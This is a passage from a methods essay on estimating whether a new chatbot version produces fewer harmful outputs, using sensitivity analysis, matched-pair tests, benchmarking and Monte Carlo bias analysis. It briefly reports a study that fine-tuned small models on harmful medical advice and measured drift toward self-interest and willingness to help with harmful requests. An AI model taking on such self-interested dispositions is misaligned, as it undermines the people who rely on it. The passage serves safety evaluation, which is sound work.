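| 1.79 | 7.4 to 23.6 | 0.31 to 1.00 | 0.19 to 1.61 |
| 2 | 6.6 to 26.4 | 0.28 to 1.12 | 0.17 to 1.80 |
| 3 | 4.4 to 39.6 | 0.19 to 1.68 | 0.12 to 2.70 |

The break-even Λ equals the observed ratio, 1.79. Including sampling error lowers it to about 1.11, so an 11% change in how common some dangerous kind of prompt was would leave the direction of the model effect uncertain. Ten times as many conversations with the same rates would raise the 1.11 to about 1.54, but no sample size could raise it above 1.79.

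The break-even value of Λ depends on the target population. If the target is any mix of the two versions' traffic, both versions' rates become uncertain, but the break-even Λ is still 1.79. If the target is instead a third population, such as a fixed sample of prompts from an earlier month, Λ limits how far each version's traffic may differ from that population. GPT-5.1's rate could then be lower than observed by a factor of Λ while GPT-5.2's is higher by the same factor. The two rates meet when Λ² = 1.79, so the break-even value is about 1.34. The two versions' traffic still differs by a factor of 1.79, because each differs from the third population by a factor of about 1.34 in opposite directions.

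Replay gave a model factor of 0.73 for this change. Ignoring sampling error, that is just outside the range for a Λ of 1.25 and well inside the range for 1.5. The sexual content figures are a harder test, because the production rate rose by a factor of 1.67 while the rate in replay on the old prompts fell to 0.67 of its earlier level. With a Λ of 1.5, the range for the model factor is 1.12 to 2.51, so a reader would conclude that GPT-5.2 was worse. The range doesn't reach replay's 0.67 until Λ is about 2.5.

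Medicine has seen a similar reversal. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, describe a 1990 review that found strong support for the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. Zhao and colleagues think the most probable reason is that the earlier studies had not adjusted enough for differences between the people they compared.

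### Using the recorded variables

When the logs contain recorded variables, the analyst adjusts for them first, and Λ then limits only the hidden differences among prompts with the same recorded values. In the invented log with two topics, standardising to the old topic shares gave the new version a rate of 36 per 100,000. The share of risky prompts had risen from 11% to 17% in role-play and from 1% to 2% in everything else. A Λ of 2 covers both changes and gives a range from 18 to 72, which includes the true rate of 24.

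If the topics had not been recorded, the analyst would start from the unadjusted 48 and would need a Λ of 2.5 to cover the full rise in risky prompts, giving a range of 19 to 120. Recording the topic removes part of the bias from the estimate and lets the analyst defend a smaller Λ.

Frauen and colleagues' version of the model lets the limit vary between recorded types, for when the analyst knows that hidden differences matter less in some of them. This can narrow the range considerably, but it adds another assumption that may be wrong. Suppose the analyst of the invented log keeps Λ at 2 for role-play but lowers it to 1.25 for other topics, believing them to be stable. The range shrinks to between 24.5 and 55.8, which just excludes the true rate of 24.

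With many recorded variables, analysts use weights instead of a table. Zhao and colleagues start from the usual inverse-probability weights and let hidden differences multiply or divide each one by up to Λ. They then find the weights that make the weighted average as high or as low as possible. The highest average comes from multiplying the weight of every outcome above some threshold by Λ and dividing the weight of every outcome below it by Λ. For yes-or-no harm, this means multiplying the weights of all harmful responses by Λ and dividing the weights of all harmless ones by Λ.

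A bootstrap accounts for sampling error. It repeatedly resamples the log with replacement, re-estimates the propensity scores, and searches again for the lowest and highest averages. The 2.5th percentile of the lowest averages and the 97.5th percentile of the highest form a 95% interval that allows for both sampling error and the limited hidden differences. The usual alternative is a standard-error formula, but each possible set of weights has its own standard error, and searching through all of them is impractical.

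In Zhao and colleagues' simulations with samples of 200, the intervals covered the full range about as often as they should when overlap was good. When some observations had propensity scores close to 0, the intervals missed it too often, and did so more often at larger values of Λ.

Rare harm creates two further problems for the bootstrap. If a few people account for many of the harmful responses, the analyst should resample whole accounts instead of single conversations, or the interval will be too narrow. If a recorded type of prompt has no harmful responses in the log, it has none in any resample either, so its estimated rate is zero for every Λ, even though the true rate may not be.

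### Why those weighting bounds are too wide

In the invented log with a Λ of 2, Zhao and colleagues' method would give a range of about 9 to 144 per 100,000, although the correct range is 18 to 72. The method finds the upper limit by doubling the weight of the harmful responses and halving the weight of the harmless ones, which quadruples the relative weight of the harmful responses. For rare harm, the limits are therefore close to p/Λ² and Λ²p.

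No change in traffic could halve the weight of almost every prompt. The weights are meant to make the new traffic match the old, so they must average 1, and one kind of prompt can become rarer only if others become more common. The weights must also average 1 within each combination of recorded values, which creates too many conditions to manage when there are many variables.

Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, proved that a single condition on the weights is enough to make the bounds sharp, meaning that with unlimited data they contain every value compatible with the assumption and no others. For the upper limit, the analyst estimates a quantile for each combination of recorded values, the outcome that a share Λ/(Λ + 1) of cases do not exceed. The weights must then reproduce the target population's average of that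 quantile.

In one of their examples, a coin flip decides who gets a treatment, and the outcome equals a recorded variable plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a Λ of 2, the data are compatible with average treated outcomes between −0.27 and 0.27. If the recorded variable has a standard deviation of 3, the earlier method's range is at least as wide as −0.85 to 0.85.

The improvement was smaller in Dorn and Guo's real data on union membership and wages among 668 American craftsmen and labourers. At a Λ of 2, their 90% interval for the effect of membership on wages was still entirely above zero, while the earlier method's interval included zero.

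Dorn and Guo's formula for the sharp bounds applies to binary outcomes such as harm, but their guarantees for estimates from a finite sample assume a continuous outcome. They conjecture that a modified procedure would work for discrete outcomes. Tan has since developed confidence intervals for binary outcomes that are valid if the propensity score model is correct.

The sharp bounds are easy to calculate when harm is rare, though, by a short argument that Dorn and Guo do not give. With a Λ of 2, the quantile in question is the value that two-thirds of the outcomes do not exceed. If fewer than a third of the responses are harmful for every recorded type of prompt, the quantile is 0 for every type. Any weights then satisfy the quantile condition, leaving only the requirement that they average 1. The sharp range therefore runs from the standardised rate divided by Λ to the standardised rate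 multiplied by Λ, which is 18 to 72 in the invented log.

Recorded variables that predict the outcome well narrow the range less for rare harm than for other outcomes. Dorn and Guo show that, for normally distributed outcomes, the range at a given Λ narrows as the recorded variables predict the outcome better. For rare harm, the upper limit stays at Λ times the standardised rate until the variables can identify prompts to which the model responds harmfully more than 1/(Λ + 1) of the time.

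Suppose a classifier isolated a small set of prompts that produced nearly all the harm, and the new version gave harmful responses to 60% of them. With a Λ of 2, that 60% could rise to at most 80%, so the overall rate could increase by only about a third instead of doubling. But even on OpenAI's challenging prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 gave an unsafe response only 7.7% of the time. To narrow the range, a classifier for ordinary traffic would have to find prompts that elicit unsafe responses much more often than those do.

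### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Λ has to cover the most extreme hidden kind of prompt, however rare it is. If a trick for getting around safeguards became 50 times as common after a release, the true Λ would be at least 50, even if only one prompt in a million used the trick and it never worked. A range calculated with a Λ of 50 would be too wide to be useful.

Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, respond to this complaint by limiting the average strength of the hidden differences. They illustrate the method with a simulated job training programme in which motivation affects who enrols, mostly among people with plenty of free time. The odds ratio reaches 19 for a few people but is far smaller for most. When Zhang and Zhao set each sensitivity model's parameter to its true value, the average-case lower limit for the average outcome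 with training was much closer to the actual average of 0 than the worst-case limit was.

Zhang and Zhao's parameter, Σ, limits the average of a squared ratio between propensity scores. When comparing old and new traffic, the corresponding ratio is each kind of prompt's frequency in the old traffic divided by its frequency in the new. Σ then limits the average of the squared ratio over the new traffic, which is 1 if the old and new traffic are identical. Zhang and Zhao assume a continuous outcome, so both this adaptation and the following calculation for yes-or-no harm are new.

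The frequency ratios act as weights that turn the new traffic into the old and average 1. The difference q − p is therefore the covariance between the weights and harm. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are at most √(Σ − 1) for the weights and exactly √(p(1 − p)) for harm. This gives an upper limit of

q ≤ p + √((Σ − 1) p(1 − p))

The limit is much more reassuring for common outcomes than for rare harm. If p is 50% and Σ is 1.01, q can be at most about 55%. If p is 13.2 per 100,000, the same Σ allows q to reach about 128 per 100,000, almost ten times p. The break-even Σ for the fall from 23.6 to 13.2 per 100,000 is only about 1.00008.

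The average-case model makes the comparison of harmful-output rates look more fragile because harmless prompts dominate the average. A dangerous kind of prompt can become twice as common with almost no effect on an average over all traffic. In the earlier illustration, risky prompts made up 0.5% of GPT-5.1's traffic and 0.27% of GPT-5.2's, and this difference was enough to explain the whole fall in the harmful-output rate. The corresponding Σ is only about 1.002, and a value so close to 1 seems hard to rule out.

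Zhang and Zhao also mention a model by Bonvini and Kennedy that limits the proportion of confounded observations. It has the same weakness here, because the differing prompts in that illustration were a very small share of the traffic.

For rare harm, a more useful average covers only the prompts that led to harmful responses. The average frequency ratio over the new version's harmful responses is exactly q/p, the factor by which that version's harmful-output rate would change on the old traffic. The viral trick that never works does not count towards this average. An analyst who thinks some kinds of prompt changed fivefold in frequency, but that those producing harm changed by a factor of 1.3 on average, can reasonably use 1.3 for the range. That judgement requires some idea of which prompts cause the harm.

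### Gamma for matched prompts

Analysts who match prompts in pairs instead of weighting them would naturally use Rosenbaum's Gamma (Γ), the largest factor by which the odds of going to the new version may differ between the two prompts in a pair. If Γ is 1, both prompts were equally likely to go to the new version.

Γ compares two prompts of the same recorded type, while Λ compares one prompt with the average for its type. Zhao and colleagues prove that if no prompt's odds differ from its type's average by a factor of more than 1.18, then the odds of any two prompts of that type differ by a factor of at most 1.18², or about 1.4. They also prove that a Γ of 1.4 guarantees a Λ of at most 1.4, provided that the hidden feature is compatible with the observed data.

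Suppose an analyst matches 200,000 prompts from the old log with 200,000 from the new one. In almost every pair, both responses are harmless, and such pairs provide no evidence about which version is safer. In 60 pairs, called discordant pairs, exactly one response is harmful. The old version produced the harmful response in 42 of them and the new version in 18.

If the versions behave identically, each discordant pair contains one prompt that would have led to harm under either version and one that would not. When Γ is 1, the harmful prompt was equally likely to have gone to either version, so the probability of a count of 42 or more is the same as that of getting at least 42 heads in 60 tosses of a fair coin, about 0.001. The observed count of 42 is therefore strong evidence against identical versions.

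Now suppose that hidden differences made the harmful prompt's odds of going to the old version up to Γ times its partner's. Given that one prompt went to each version, the probability that the harmful one went to the old version is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). For a Γ of 1.5, this maximum is 0.6, and the probability that the harmful prompt went to the old version in at least 42 of 60 pairs can rise to about 0.07.

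| Γ | Largest chance that the harmful prompt went to the old version | Largest p-value for 42 pairs out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.043 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.072 |

The p-value crosses the conventional limit of 0.05 at a Γ of just over 1.4. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* calls this break-even point the sensitivity value. Whether 1.4 is high depends on the setting. In *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus*, a study of whether people copy their companions' purchases, the break-even values ranged from 1.43 for buying a pastry with a breakfast drink to 7.22 for buying a condiment with lunch, so 1.4 would be at the bottom of that range.

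The Γ at which the test loses significance differs from the Γ at which the estimated effect disappears. The old version accounted for 42 discordant pairs and the new one for 18, a ratio of 2.33. If the versions were identical, a Γ of 2.33 would make 42 the expected count for the old version. With a Γ of 1.4, the old version's rate on matched prompts would be between 1.67 and 3.27 times the new version's, before allowing for sampling error. As in the running example, allowing for sampling error makes the result much less robust to hidden differences.

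Rosenbaum's test also evaluates the hypothesis that the version made no difference to any prompt, while the Λ range concerns the average difference over a target population. Rejecting that hypothesis would show that the two versions behave differently on at least some prompts. Turning the test into a range of effects usually requires assuming that the effect is the same in every case, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but a model update may well improve some responses and worsen others.

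Γ combines no information about how strongly the hidden feature affects harm, because the test assumes the worst possible link. Paul Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber's "amplification" formula translates a single Γ into two separate strengths. Let a be the factor by which the hidden feature changes the odds that a prompt went to the old version instead of its partner, and b the factor by which it changes the odds that the prompt, instead of its partner, led to harm. Then

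Γ = (ab + 1) / (a + b)

With a = 2 and b = 3, this gives 7/5, or 1.4. So a hidden feature that doubled the odds of going to the old version and tripled the odds of harm would bring the matched comparison close to losing significance. The same is true with a = 3 and b = 2, or with both at about 2.4.

A feature that raised the odds of harm a hundredfold would need an a of only about 1.41. Reporting two moderate strengths can therefore make the result look more robust than it is, as with the E-value.

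## How should the size of the hidden difference be chosen?

Λ and the other sensitivity parameters cannot be estimated from the logs, because very different values fit the same data equally well. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the rate of non-violent wrongdoing fell to 0.56 times its earlier level. If the prompts stayed equally risky, the model factor was 0.56. If the change of prompts lowered the rate by a quarter, the model factor was 0.75, and if it raised the rate by half, the model factor was 0.37. In each case the prompt and model factors multiply to 0.56, so the predicted rates are the same. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, likewise says that when a trial's participants differ from the wider population, the data identify neither the bias nor the nature of the omitted variable.

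The break-even value of 1.79 is how far the prompts must have lowered the rate to explain the whole fall, but it doesn't show whether prompts ever lower it that far. For this reason, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) decline to set a universal threshold in *Making sense of sensitivity*. They think a given break-even strength can be reassuring when researchers know how cases came to be in each group, but mean very little when they don't. Nobody knows how a chatbot's users came to be in each group, so the analyst needs a reference point from outside the comparison.

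### Comparing with a recorded variable

Benchmarking uses a recorded variable as a stand-in for the hidden one. The analyst drops the variable from the adjustment, sees how far the estimate moves, and asks whether a hidden feature could matter as much. In the invented log with two topics, adjusting for topic gave the new version a rate of 36 per 100,000, against 30 for the old one. Without that adjustment, the new version's rate is 48, so topic moves the estimate by a factor of 1.33. Removing the apparent rise would take a factor of only 1.2, or about 0.6 times topic's effect on a log scale, so the rise is weak evidence that the new version is worse. In this example, the new version is in fact safer. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) defines a similar multiple for opinion polls and treats a value above 1 as reassuring if the recorded variable is important.

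The benchmark is less good at setting a range. Moving 36 by a factor of 1.33 in either direction gives 27 to 48, which misses the true rate of 24. The analyst could instead take Λ from the topic shares. Role-play doubled from 10% to 20% of prompts, so Λ is 2 and the range is 18 to 72, which includes 24. This range is wider because it allows the hidden feature to have any link to harm, while the factor of 1.33 reflects topic's own rather weak link. Role-play prompts are six times as likely as others to get a harmful response, but risky prompts are 101 times as likely as ordinary ones. As *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) explains, using Λ this way still assumes that omitting the hidden variable causes the same worst-case error for an individual as omitting the recorded one.

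A naive benchmark measures the recorded variable's links to the treatment and the outcome and assigns them to the hidden variable. This can mislead even when the two variables are equally strong. Cinelli and Hazlett show this with simulated data in which the treatment has no effect. A recorded variable X and a hidden variable Z are independent, and each raises both the treatment and the outcome by the same amount. Adjusting for X alone gives a false effect of 0.5. If an investigator correctly believes that Z is just like X and uses the naive benchmark, the corrected effect is 0.31 instead of zero.

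The naive benchmark makes two mistakes, and Cinelli and Hazlett's *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking* provides code to reproduce them. X, Z and random noise contribute equally to the treatment, so X explains a third of its variation. Z explains half of the variation that remains after accounting for X. The correction needs this second figure, but the naive benchmark uses the first. The other mistake comes from holding the treatment fixed. Among cases with the same treatment level, a high X tends to go with a low Z, because the two together produced that level. Z then cancels part of X's link to the outcome, and the regression gives X a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1. As a result, the analyst assumes that Z explains 10% of the remaining variation in the outcome, when it explains a third.

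Cinelli and Hazlett's formal bound corrects both mistakes. The investigator assumes that the hidden variable explains at most k times as much variation as a chosen recorded variable, then calculates the largest bias this allows. With k = 1, the simulated effect correctly drops to zero. Cinelli and Hazlett also apply the bound to a real study of whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more favourable to peace. The estimated effect is 0.097 on an index of attitudes. A hidden variable as strong as gender could reduce it to 0.08, and one three times as strong could reduce it to 0.03. The bound is persuasive because they chose gender based on how the attacks were carried out. The attackers targeted women for sexual violence and knew almost nothing about individual villagers other than their gender.

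The formula cannot supply such an argument for chat logs. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) says that benchmarks imply no limit on the real confounder unless it resembles the recorded variables in a strong sense, and *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns against using them to rule out confounding. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) notes that even formal benchmarks require the hidden variable to be unrelated to the recorded ones. That condition is implausible for user intent, which is surely related to topic. By contrast, *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) argues that the size of the recorded shift between two populations can bound the size of the unrecorded one.

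In at least one real comparison, something unrecorded seems to have mattered about four times as much as everything recorded. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, reanalysed how minimum wage rises in 2007 affected teenage employment, using 584 counties in states that raised the wage and 1,377 in states that did not. The two groups of counties differed greatly in population, education and poverty, yet adjusting for all the recorded characteristics moved the estimated effect by only 0.9 percentage points, from −2.8% to −3.7%. Even after adjustment, employment trends had already diverged by 3.8% in 2006, before the wage rises. Using the 0.9-point change as a benchmark would therefore probably have understated the hidden difference.

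Benchmarking the hidden difference against weak recorded variables makes a result look robust, a problem Cinelli and Hazlett call a moral hazard. For harmful outputs, a classifier's estimate of each prompt's risk would be a more demanding benchmark than language or prompt length.

An estimate can also pass a demanding benchmark and still be the wrong size. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) compares adjusted estimates from users who could opt in to a new Windows feature with the results of an experiment in which Microsoft switched it on for randomly chosen devices. The opt-in data suggested that the feature made one outcome 54% less likely, but the experiment put the fall at 43%. A hidden variable comparable to the strongest recorded one was unlikely to reduce the effect to zero, so the estimate passed the usual test. Yet a hidden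 difference of only a factor of about 1.24 would explain the error, while removing the effect would take a factor of 2.17. The paper recommends testing against other values as well as zero when the size of an effect matters.

### Comparing one version with itself

A null comparison does not need a stand-in. The analyst compares harmful-output rates from two periods in which the same version was running. The model has not changed, so any difference must come from the prompts or the measurement. Repeating this for many pairs of periods shows how large a difference can appear without a model effect. The periods should be as long and as far apart as those in the comparison between versions, because adjacent weeks may differ less than adjacent months.

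The method needs a lot of data when the harm is rare. GPT-5.1's sample covers four weeks and about 200,000 conversations, but each half contains only about 24 cases of non-violent wrongdoing. Even if nothing had changed between the halves, sampling error would make their rates differ by a factor of at least 1.77 about one time in 20. A difference that size would look like proof that differences in prompts can reach the break-even value of 1.79, even though it might be due to chance.

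A comparison that finds no difference should therefore be reported with the smallest change it could have detected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does this for tests with fixed questions. He fine-tuned two small open models on varying amounts of harmful medical advice and tested whether they became more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model also answered every question twice. The two sets of answers had no true difference, so any measured difference between them was noise. On self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance.

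Kaplan also reports the minimum detectable drift, which is the smallest change his test would detect 80% of the time and equals 2.8 standard errors. For his questions on self-interest, it ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. By the same rule, a null comparison of production rates would need about 315 harmful responses in each period to detect a change in prompts that multiplied the rate by 1.25. At GPT-5.1's rate of non-violent wrongdoing, that means 1.3 million conversations per period.

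When a test detects no difference, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. By this measure, one heavily fine-tuned model stayed within 3 points of its reference. For GPT-5.1, even if both halves of the deployment had identical counts, the bound would be a ratio of about 1.6. A finding of "no significant change during the deployment" would then be compatible with prompts that raised the rate by 60% or lowered it by 38%.

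Kaplan asks the same questions every time, so his null test measures variation in the model's answers and the grading, but not in the prompts. It is useful alongside a null comparison of real traffic, which contains both kinds of variation. His results also show how scores can change when the model is supposedly unchanged. The same model's scores differed by up to 3 points between server instances, and one fine-tuned model that looked normal when it reasoned before answering scored 30 points lower with reasoning switched off. A company that shortens its chatbot's reasoning to save money, or edits the system prompt, spoils the null comparison. The weekly rates that Williams and colleagues compared have the same weakness.

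A quiet period before a release is also weak evidence about the release. Wang and colleagues note that trends can run in parallel before a policy change and diverge afterwards. A launch brings press coverage, returning users and people who want to test the new version's limits. An ordinary two weeks of the old deployment would include none of these. The null comparison is therefore better used as a lower limit on Λ than as an upper one.

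### Outcomes and traffic that should not change

A negative control is a comparison in which the new version can have no effect but a hidden difference would still show up. The first message that each account sends after a release is a good candidate, because its sender has not yet used the new version. If a fixed classifier finds that requests for help with fraud have become 1.79 times rarer among those messages, a change in traffic is a likely cause of the fall in harm. If the share of these requests is steady, the classifier may still have missed disguised ones. First messages also don't show how conversations develop later.

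Traffic that never received the new version can serve as another control. Suppose some customers stay on the old version, and their harmful-output rate falls from 20 to 16 per 100,000 in the weeks around the release. Their model didn't change, so changes in their prompts multiplied the rate by 0.8. Suppose also that the rate in the traffic that switched fell to 0.56 of its earlier value. If prompts changed in the same way in both groups, that 0.56 is the product of 0.8 for the prompts and 0.70 for the model. This is the difference-in-differences method on a ratio scale. Its assumption may fail, because the prompts of companies that pay to stay on an old version may not change in the same way as those of people who ask a chatbot about fraud. The control accounts for events that affect both groups, such as a war or a school holiday, but not for new users attracted by the release.

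The replay results are evidence against using one category of harm as a control for another, for example by checking that self-harm rates stayed level after an update aimed at fraud. In December 2025, the same change of traffic roughly halved GPT-5.2's rate of hate and multiplied its rate of sexual content by 2.65. Young and Dillon found a similar mismatch on Windows devices. Adjusting for the recorded variables removed all the bias for a general measure of performance, but nothing they tried came close to removing it for the outcome that the feature targeted. Checking only the general measure would have missed that remaining bias. Cinelli and Hazlett write more generally that such placebo tests can be consistent with no hidden confounding but are "not dispositive".

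### Prompt changes at past releases

The most direct guide to the size of the hidden difference is the prompt-mix factor measured by replay at earlier releases, because it is on the same scale as the break-even value. The median of the 18 factors calculated for the GPT-5 series was 1.44, below the 1.79 needed to explain the fall in non-violent wrongdoing. Six of the 18 reached 1.79, but five of those raised the rate, and only the factor for hate in December lowered it. If rises and falls are equally likely, a change of prompts would lower a category's rate by this much about one time in six. Prompts alone are therefore an unlikely but plausible explanation for the fall. Allowing for sampling error lowers the break-even value to 1.11, which 16 of the 18 factors reached, and six of those lowered the rate.

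The conclusion depends on the limit. With a limit of 1.44, the model factor lies between 0.39 and 0.81, a clear improvement before allowing for sampling error. But 1.44 is the median of the 18 past factors, so this limit would be too low half the time. A limit of 2 covers 14 of the 18, but with it the new model could be slightly worse than the old one. A limit below 2 is hard to justify from this record, although sampling error somewhat exaggerates the spread of the raw factors.

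One release can also be a poor guide to the next. An analyst preparing for GPT-5.2 would have had only the nine factors from November, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. Their median was 1.18, and two of the nine reached 1.79. The nine factors from December had a median of 1.70, and four reached 1.79. Some of the increase may come from changes in the replay system, but November's median would have been too low a limit for eight of the nine categories in December. November's largest factor, 2.74, would have been high enough for seven.

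These releases were also fairly similar products, since each was a Thinking model in ChatGPT that replaced the one before. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning new things that a model can do. When a release lets a chatbot control a browser or act for days without supervision, people send tasks that no earlier traffic contained, so the past factors contain no information about them. The analyst can report the harm from those tasks separately and apply the past factors to the remaining traffic. The factors may still be too small for that traffic, because a new ability can attract people who also use the ordinary chat differently.

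Expert judgement can help where past measurements are lacking. A company could ask its abuse investigators how much the prompts alone might change each rate, and have each of them give a range privately before any discussion. The investigators may be overconfident, but the company can check this by asking them for 90% ranges for factors already measured in past releases, provided that they have not seen the results. A well-calibrated investigator's ranges should contain about 16 of 18 measured factors.

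### Choosing before seeing the result

All these yardsticks leave room for choice, so an analyst who already knows the result can choose the Λ that supports a preferred conclusion. For the fall in non-violent wrongdoing, a Λ of 1.5 leaves an improvement of at least 16%, while a Λ of 2 leaves the direction of the change uncertain. Both values sound moderate, and an analyst could defend 1.5 by citing the median factor or 2 by citing the tail. Readers would not know which value the analyst would have chosen if the rate had risen.

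The remedy is to choose the analysis before anyone sees the new version's rate. A dated public plan would name the harm categories, the target population, the periods, the recorded variables for adjustment and benchmarking, the limit on hidden differences, and the range that would count as an improvement. The categories need to be named in advance because the largest of many changes is usually partly due to chance. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that harmful training lowered one model's score on self-interest by about 18 points. He therefore chose that trait for the main study, wrote new questions, and found a drop of 12 points. But he admits that he did not set the reference values for his equivalence bounds before taking the measurements.

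Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much later decisions can matter. They registered their predictions on 6 March 2026 and updated them on 20 April after improving the replay system, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production outcomes. They then corrected the challenging-prompt baseline and a transcription error that had made their method look better by putting GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The p-value for comparing replay with the challenging prompts was 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections.

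Each of those changes had a sound reason, and readers can judge them because the team published all three sets of results. Analysts should report changes to a sensitivity limit the same way. If an analyst discovers after the release that a new group of users has arrived, raising Λ is sensible, but the report should also give the range under the original limit. Fixing a limit in advance lets others compare it with the prompt-mix factor that replay later measures, and use the error to set the next limit. It does not make the limit correct, and a company could register one that is far too small.

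## How does a Monte Carlo analysis combine the uncertainties?

Setting a limit such as Λ = 1.5 rules out larger hidden differences but doesn't indicate which of the remaining ones are more likely. Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis replaces the limit with a probability distribution. A computer draws a hidden difference at random from this distribution, corrects the observed ratio for it, adds sampling error, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the corrected ratios reflects both sampling error and uncertainty about the hidden difference.

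Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, applied the method to an old study in which coffee drinkers had 2.75 times the odds of pancreatic cancer, with a 95% interval from 1.66 to 4.55. They first tried eight combinations of how common a hidden trait might be and how strongly it might be linked to coffee and to cancer. Across the eight resulting intervals, the lowest limit was 1.31 and the highest was 5.52. That range is very cautious because each end combines the most extreme trait with the most extreme sampling error. When they drew 50,000 combinations at random within the same bounds, 95% of the results fell between 1.64 and 4.59.

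### The algorithm

The approach draws heavily on *Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, in which Greenland (2005) sought to combine all the major sources of uncertainty in one model. *Applying Quantitative Bias Analysis to Epidemiologic Data*, by Lash, Fox and Fink, is a textbook on methods of this kind. Epidemiologists call the wider practice quantitative bias analysis, and they call the numbers that describe a possible bias its bias parameters. For two harmful-output rates, the steps are as follows.

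1. State a probability distribution for each bias parameter, such as the prompt-mix factor.
2. Draw one value from each distribution.
3. Calculate the bias factor that those values imply. If the analyst drew the prompt-mix factor itself, this step is already done.
4. Divide the observed ratio of the two rates by the bias factor.
5. Multiply the result by a random sampling error, whose spread comes from the number of harmful responses in each sample.
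6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, say 100,000.
7. Report the median of the corrected ratios, the interval that holds the middle 95% of them, and the share below 1, which is the share of draws in which the new version is safer.

The rate of non-violent wrongdoing fell from 23.6 per 100,000 under GPT-5.1 to 13.2 under GPT-5.2, a ratio of 0.56. Suppose the first draw gives a prompt-mix factor of 1.22, meaning the new prompts raised the rate by 22%. The corrected ratio is 0.56/1.22, or 0.46. If the same draw gives a sampling-error factor of 1.13, multiplying by it brings the ratio to 0.52, so the new version's rate is 48% lower in this draw. The next draw might give a prompt-mix factor of 0.5 and make the new version look worse than the old one.

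### Results for the fall in non-violent wrongdoing

The results for the GPT-5 series here and below are new calculations from the rates that Williams and colleagues published. They are the values that a long simulation would approach. The prompt-mix factor has a log-normal distribution centred on 1, meaning its natural logarithm follows a bell curve around zero. A rise by some factor is therefore as likely as a fall by the same factor.

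| Standard deviation of the log prompt-mix factor | Range holding 95% of prompt-mix factors | Median model factor | 95% interval for the model factor | Draws in which GPT-5.2 is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no hidden difference) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 99% |
| 0.4 | 0.46 to 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.22 to 1.4 | 89% |
| 0.68 | 0.26 to 3.8 | 0.56 | 0.14 to 2.3 | 79% |

The 0.68 comes from the 18 prompt-mix factors measured by replay. Removing sampling error lowers it to 0.56, which gives 83%. An analyst who chose 0.4 would assume that prompts change less than they did at the two earlier releases.

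This example can be worked out without a simulation. On the log scale, both uncertainties follow bell curves, so their variances add. The standard deviation is 0.24 for sampling error and 0.68 for the prompts, giving a combined standard deviation of √(0.24² + 0.68²), or 0.72. The combined curve is centred at the logarithm of 0.56, which is −0.58. Zero is 0.80 standard deviations above that centre, so 79% of the curve lies below zero. Simulation becomes useful when the distributions have awkward shapes or the correction involves more than multiplication.

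The shape of the distribution matters less than its width. If the prompt-mix factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between a half and 2 on a log scale, and cannot fall outside that range, the standard deviation is again 0.4 and the share is 88% instead of 89%. Gustafson and McCandless likewise found virtually no change in their interval when they replaced flat distributions with bell curves. But a flat distribution is hard to defend, because four of the 18 measured factors fell outside the range from a half to 2.

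Sexual content is a useful check because the production rate rose by a factor of 1.67, while the model factor estimated from replay was 0.67. With a standard deviation of 0.4, GPT-5.2 is safer in 11% of draws, and the 95% interval for the model factor (0.74 to 3.8) excludes the replay estimate. With a standard deviation of 0.68, GPT-5.2 is safer in 23% of draws, and the interval (0.43 to 6.5) includes the estimate. This is a lenient test of the 0.68 value, which is partly based on the sexual content factor.

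### Drawing the risky prompts separately

An analyst who knows something about the traffic may prefer to draw three quantities instead of the prompt-mix factor: the share of risky prompts in the old traffic, their share in the new traffic, and the risk ratio r between risky prompts and the rest. The formula for a single hidden feature then gives the bias factor. Suppose all three quantities have log-normal distributions, with a best guess of 0.5% for each share (95% range 0.23% to 1.1%) and 5,000 for r (range 1,000 to 25,000).

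The result depends heavily on whether the two shares vary together.

| Correlation between the logs of the two shares | Range holding 95% of prompt-mix factors | 95% interval for the model factor | Draws in which GPT-5.2 is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 to 2.9 | 0.18 to 1.8 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 to 2.1 | 0.23 to 1.4 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 to 1.6 | 0.29 to 1.1 | 96% |

Independent draws will sometimes pair an old share of 0.25% with a new share of 1%, a fourfold change in about a month. But much of the uncertainty is about how common risky prompts are overall. If they are rarer than the analyst thinks, they are probably rarer in both months. An error common to both shares largely cancels when one rate is divided by the other. If s is the standard deviation of each log share and ρ is their correlation, the log of the ratio between the shares has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − ρ)). When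 s is 0.4, this is 0.57 for independent shares and 0.25 for a correlation of 0.8.

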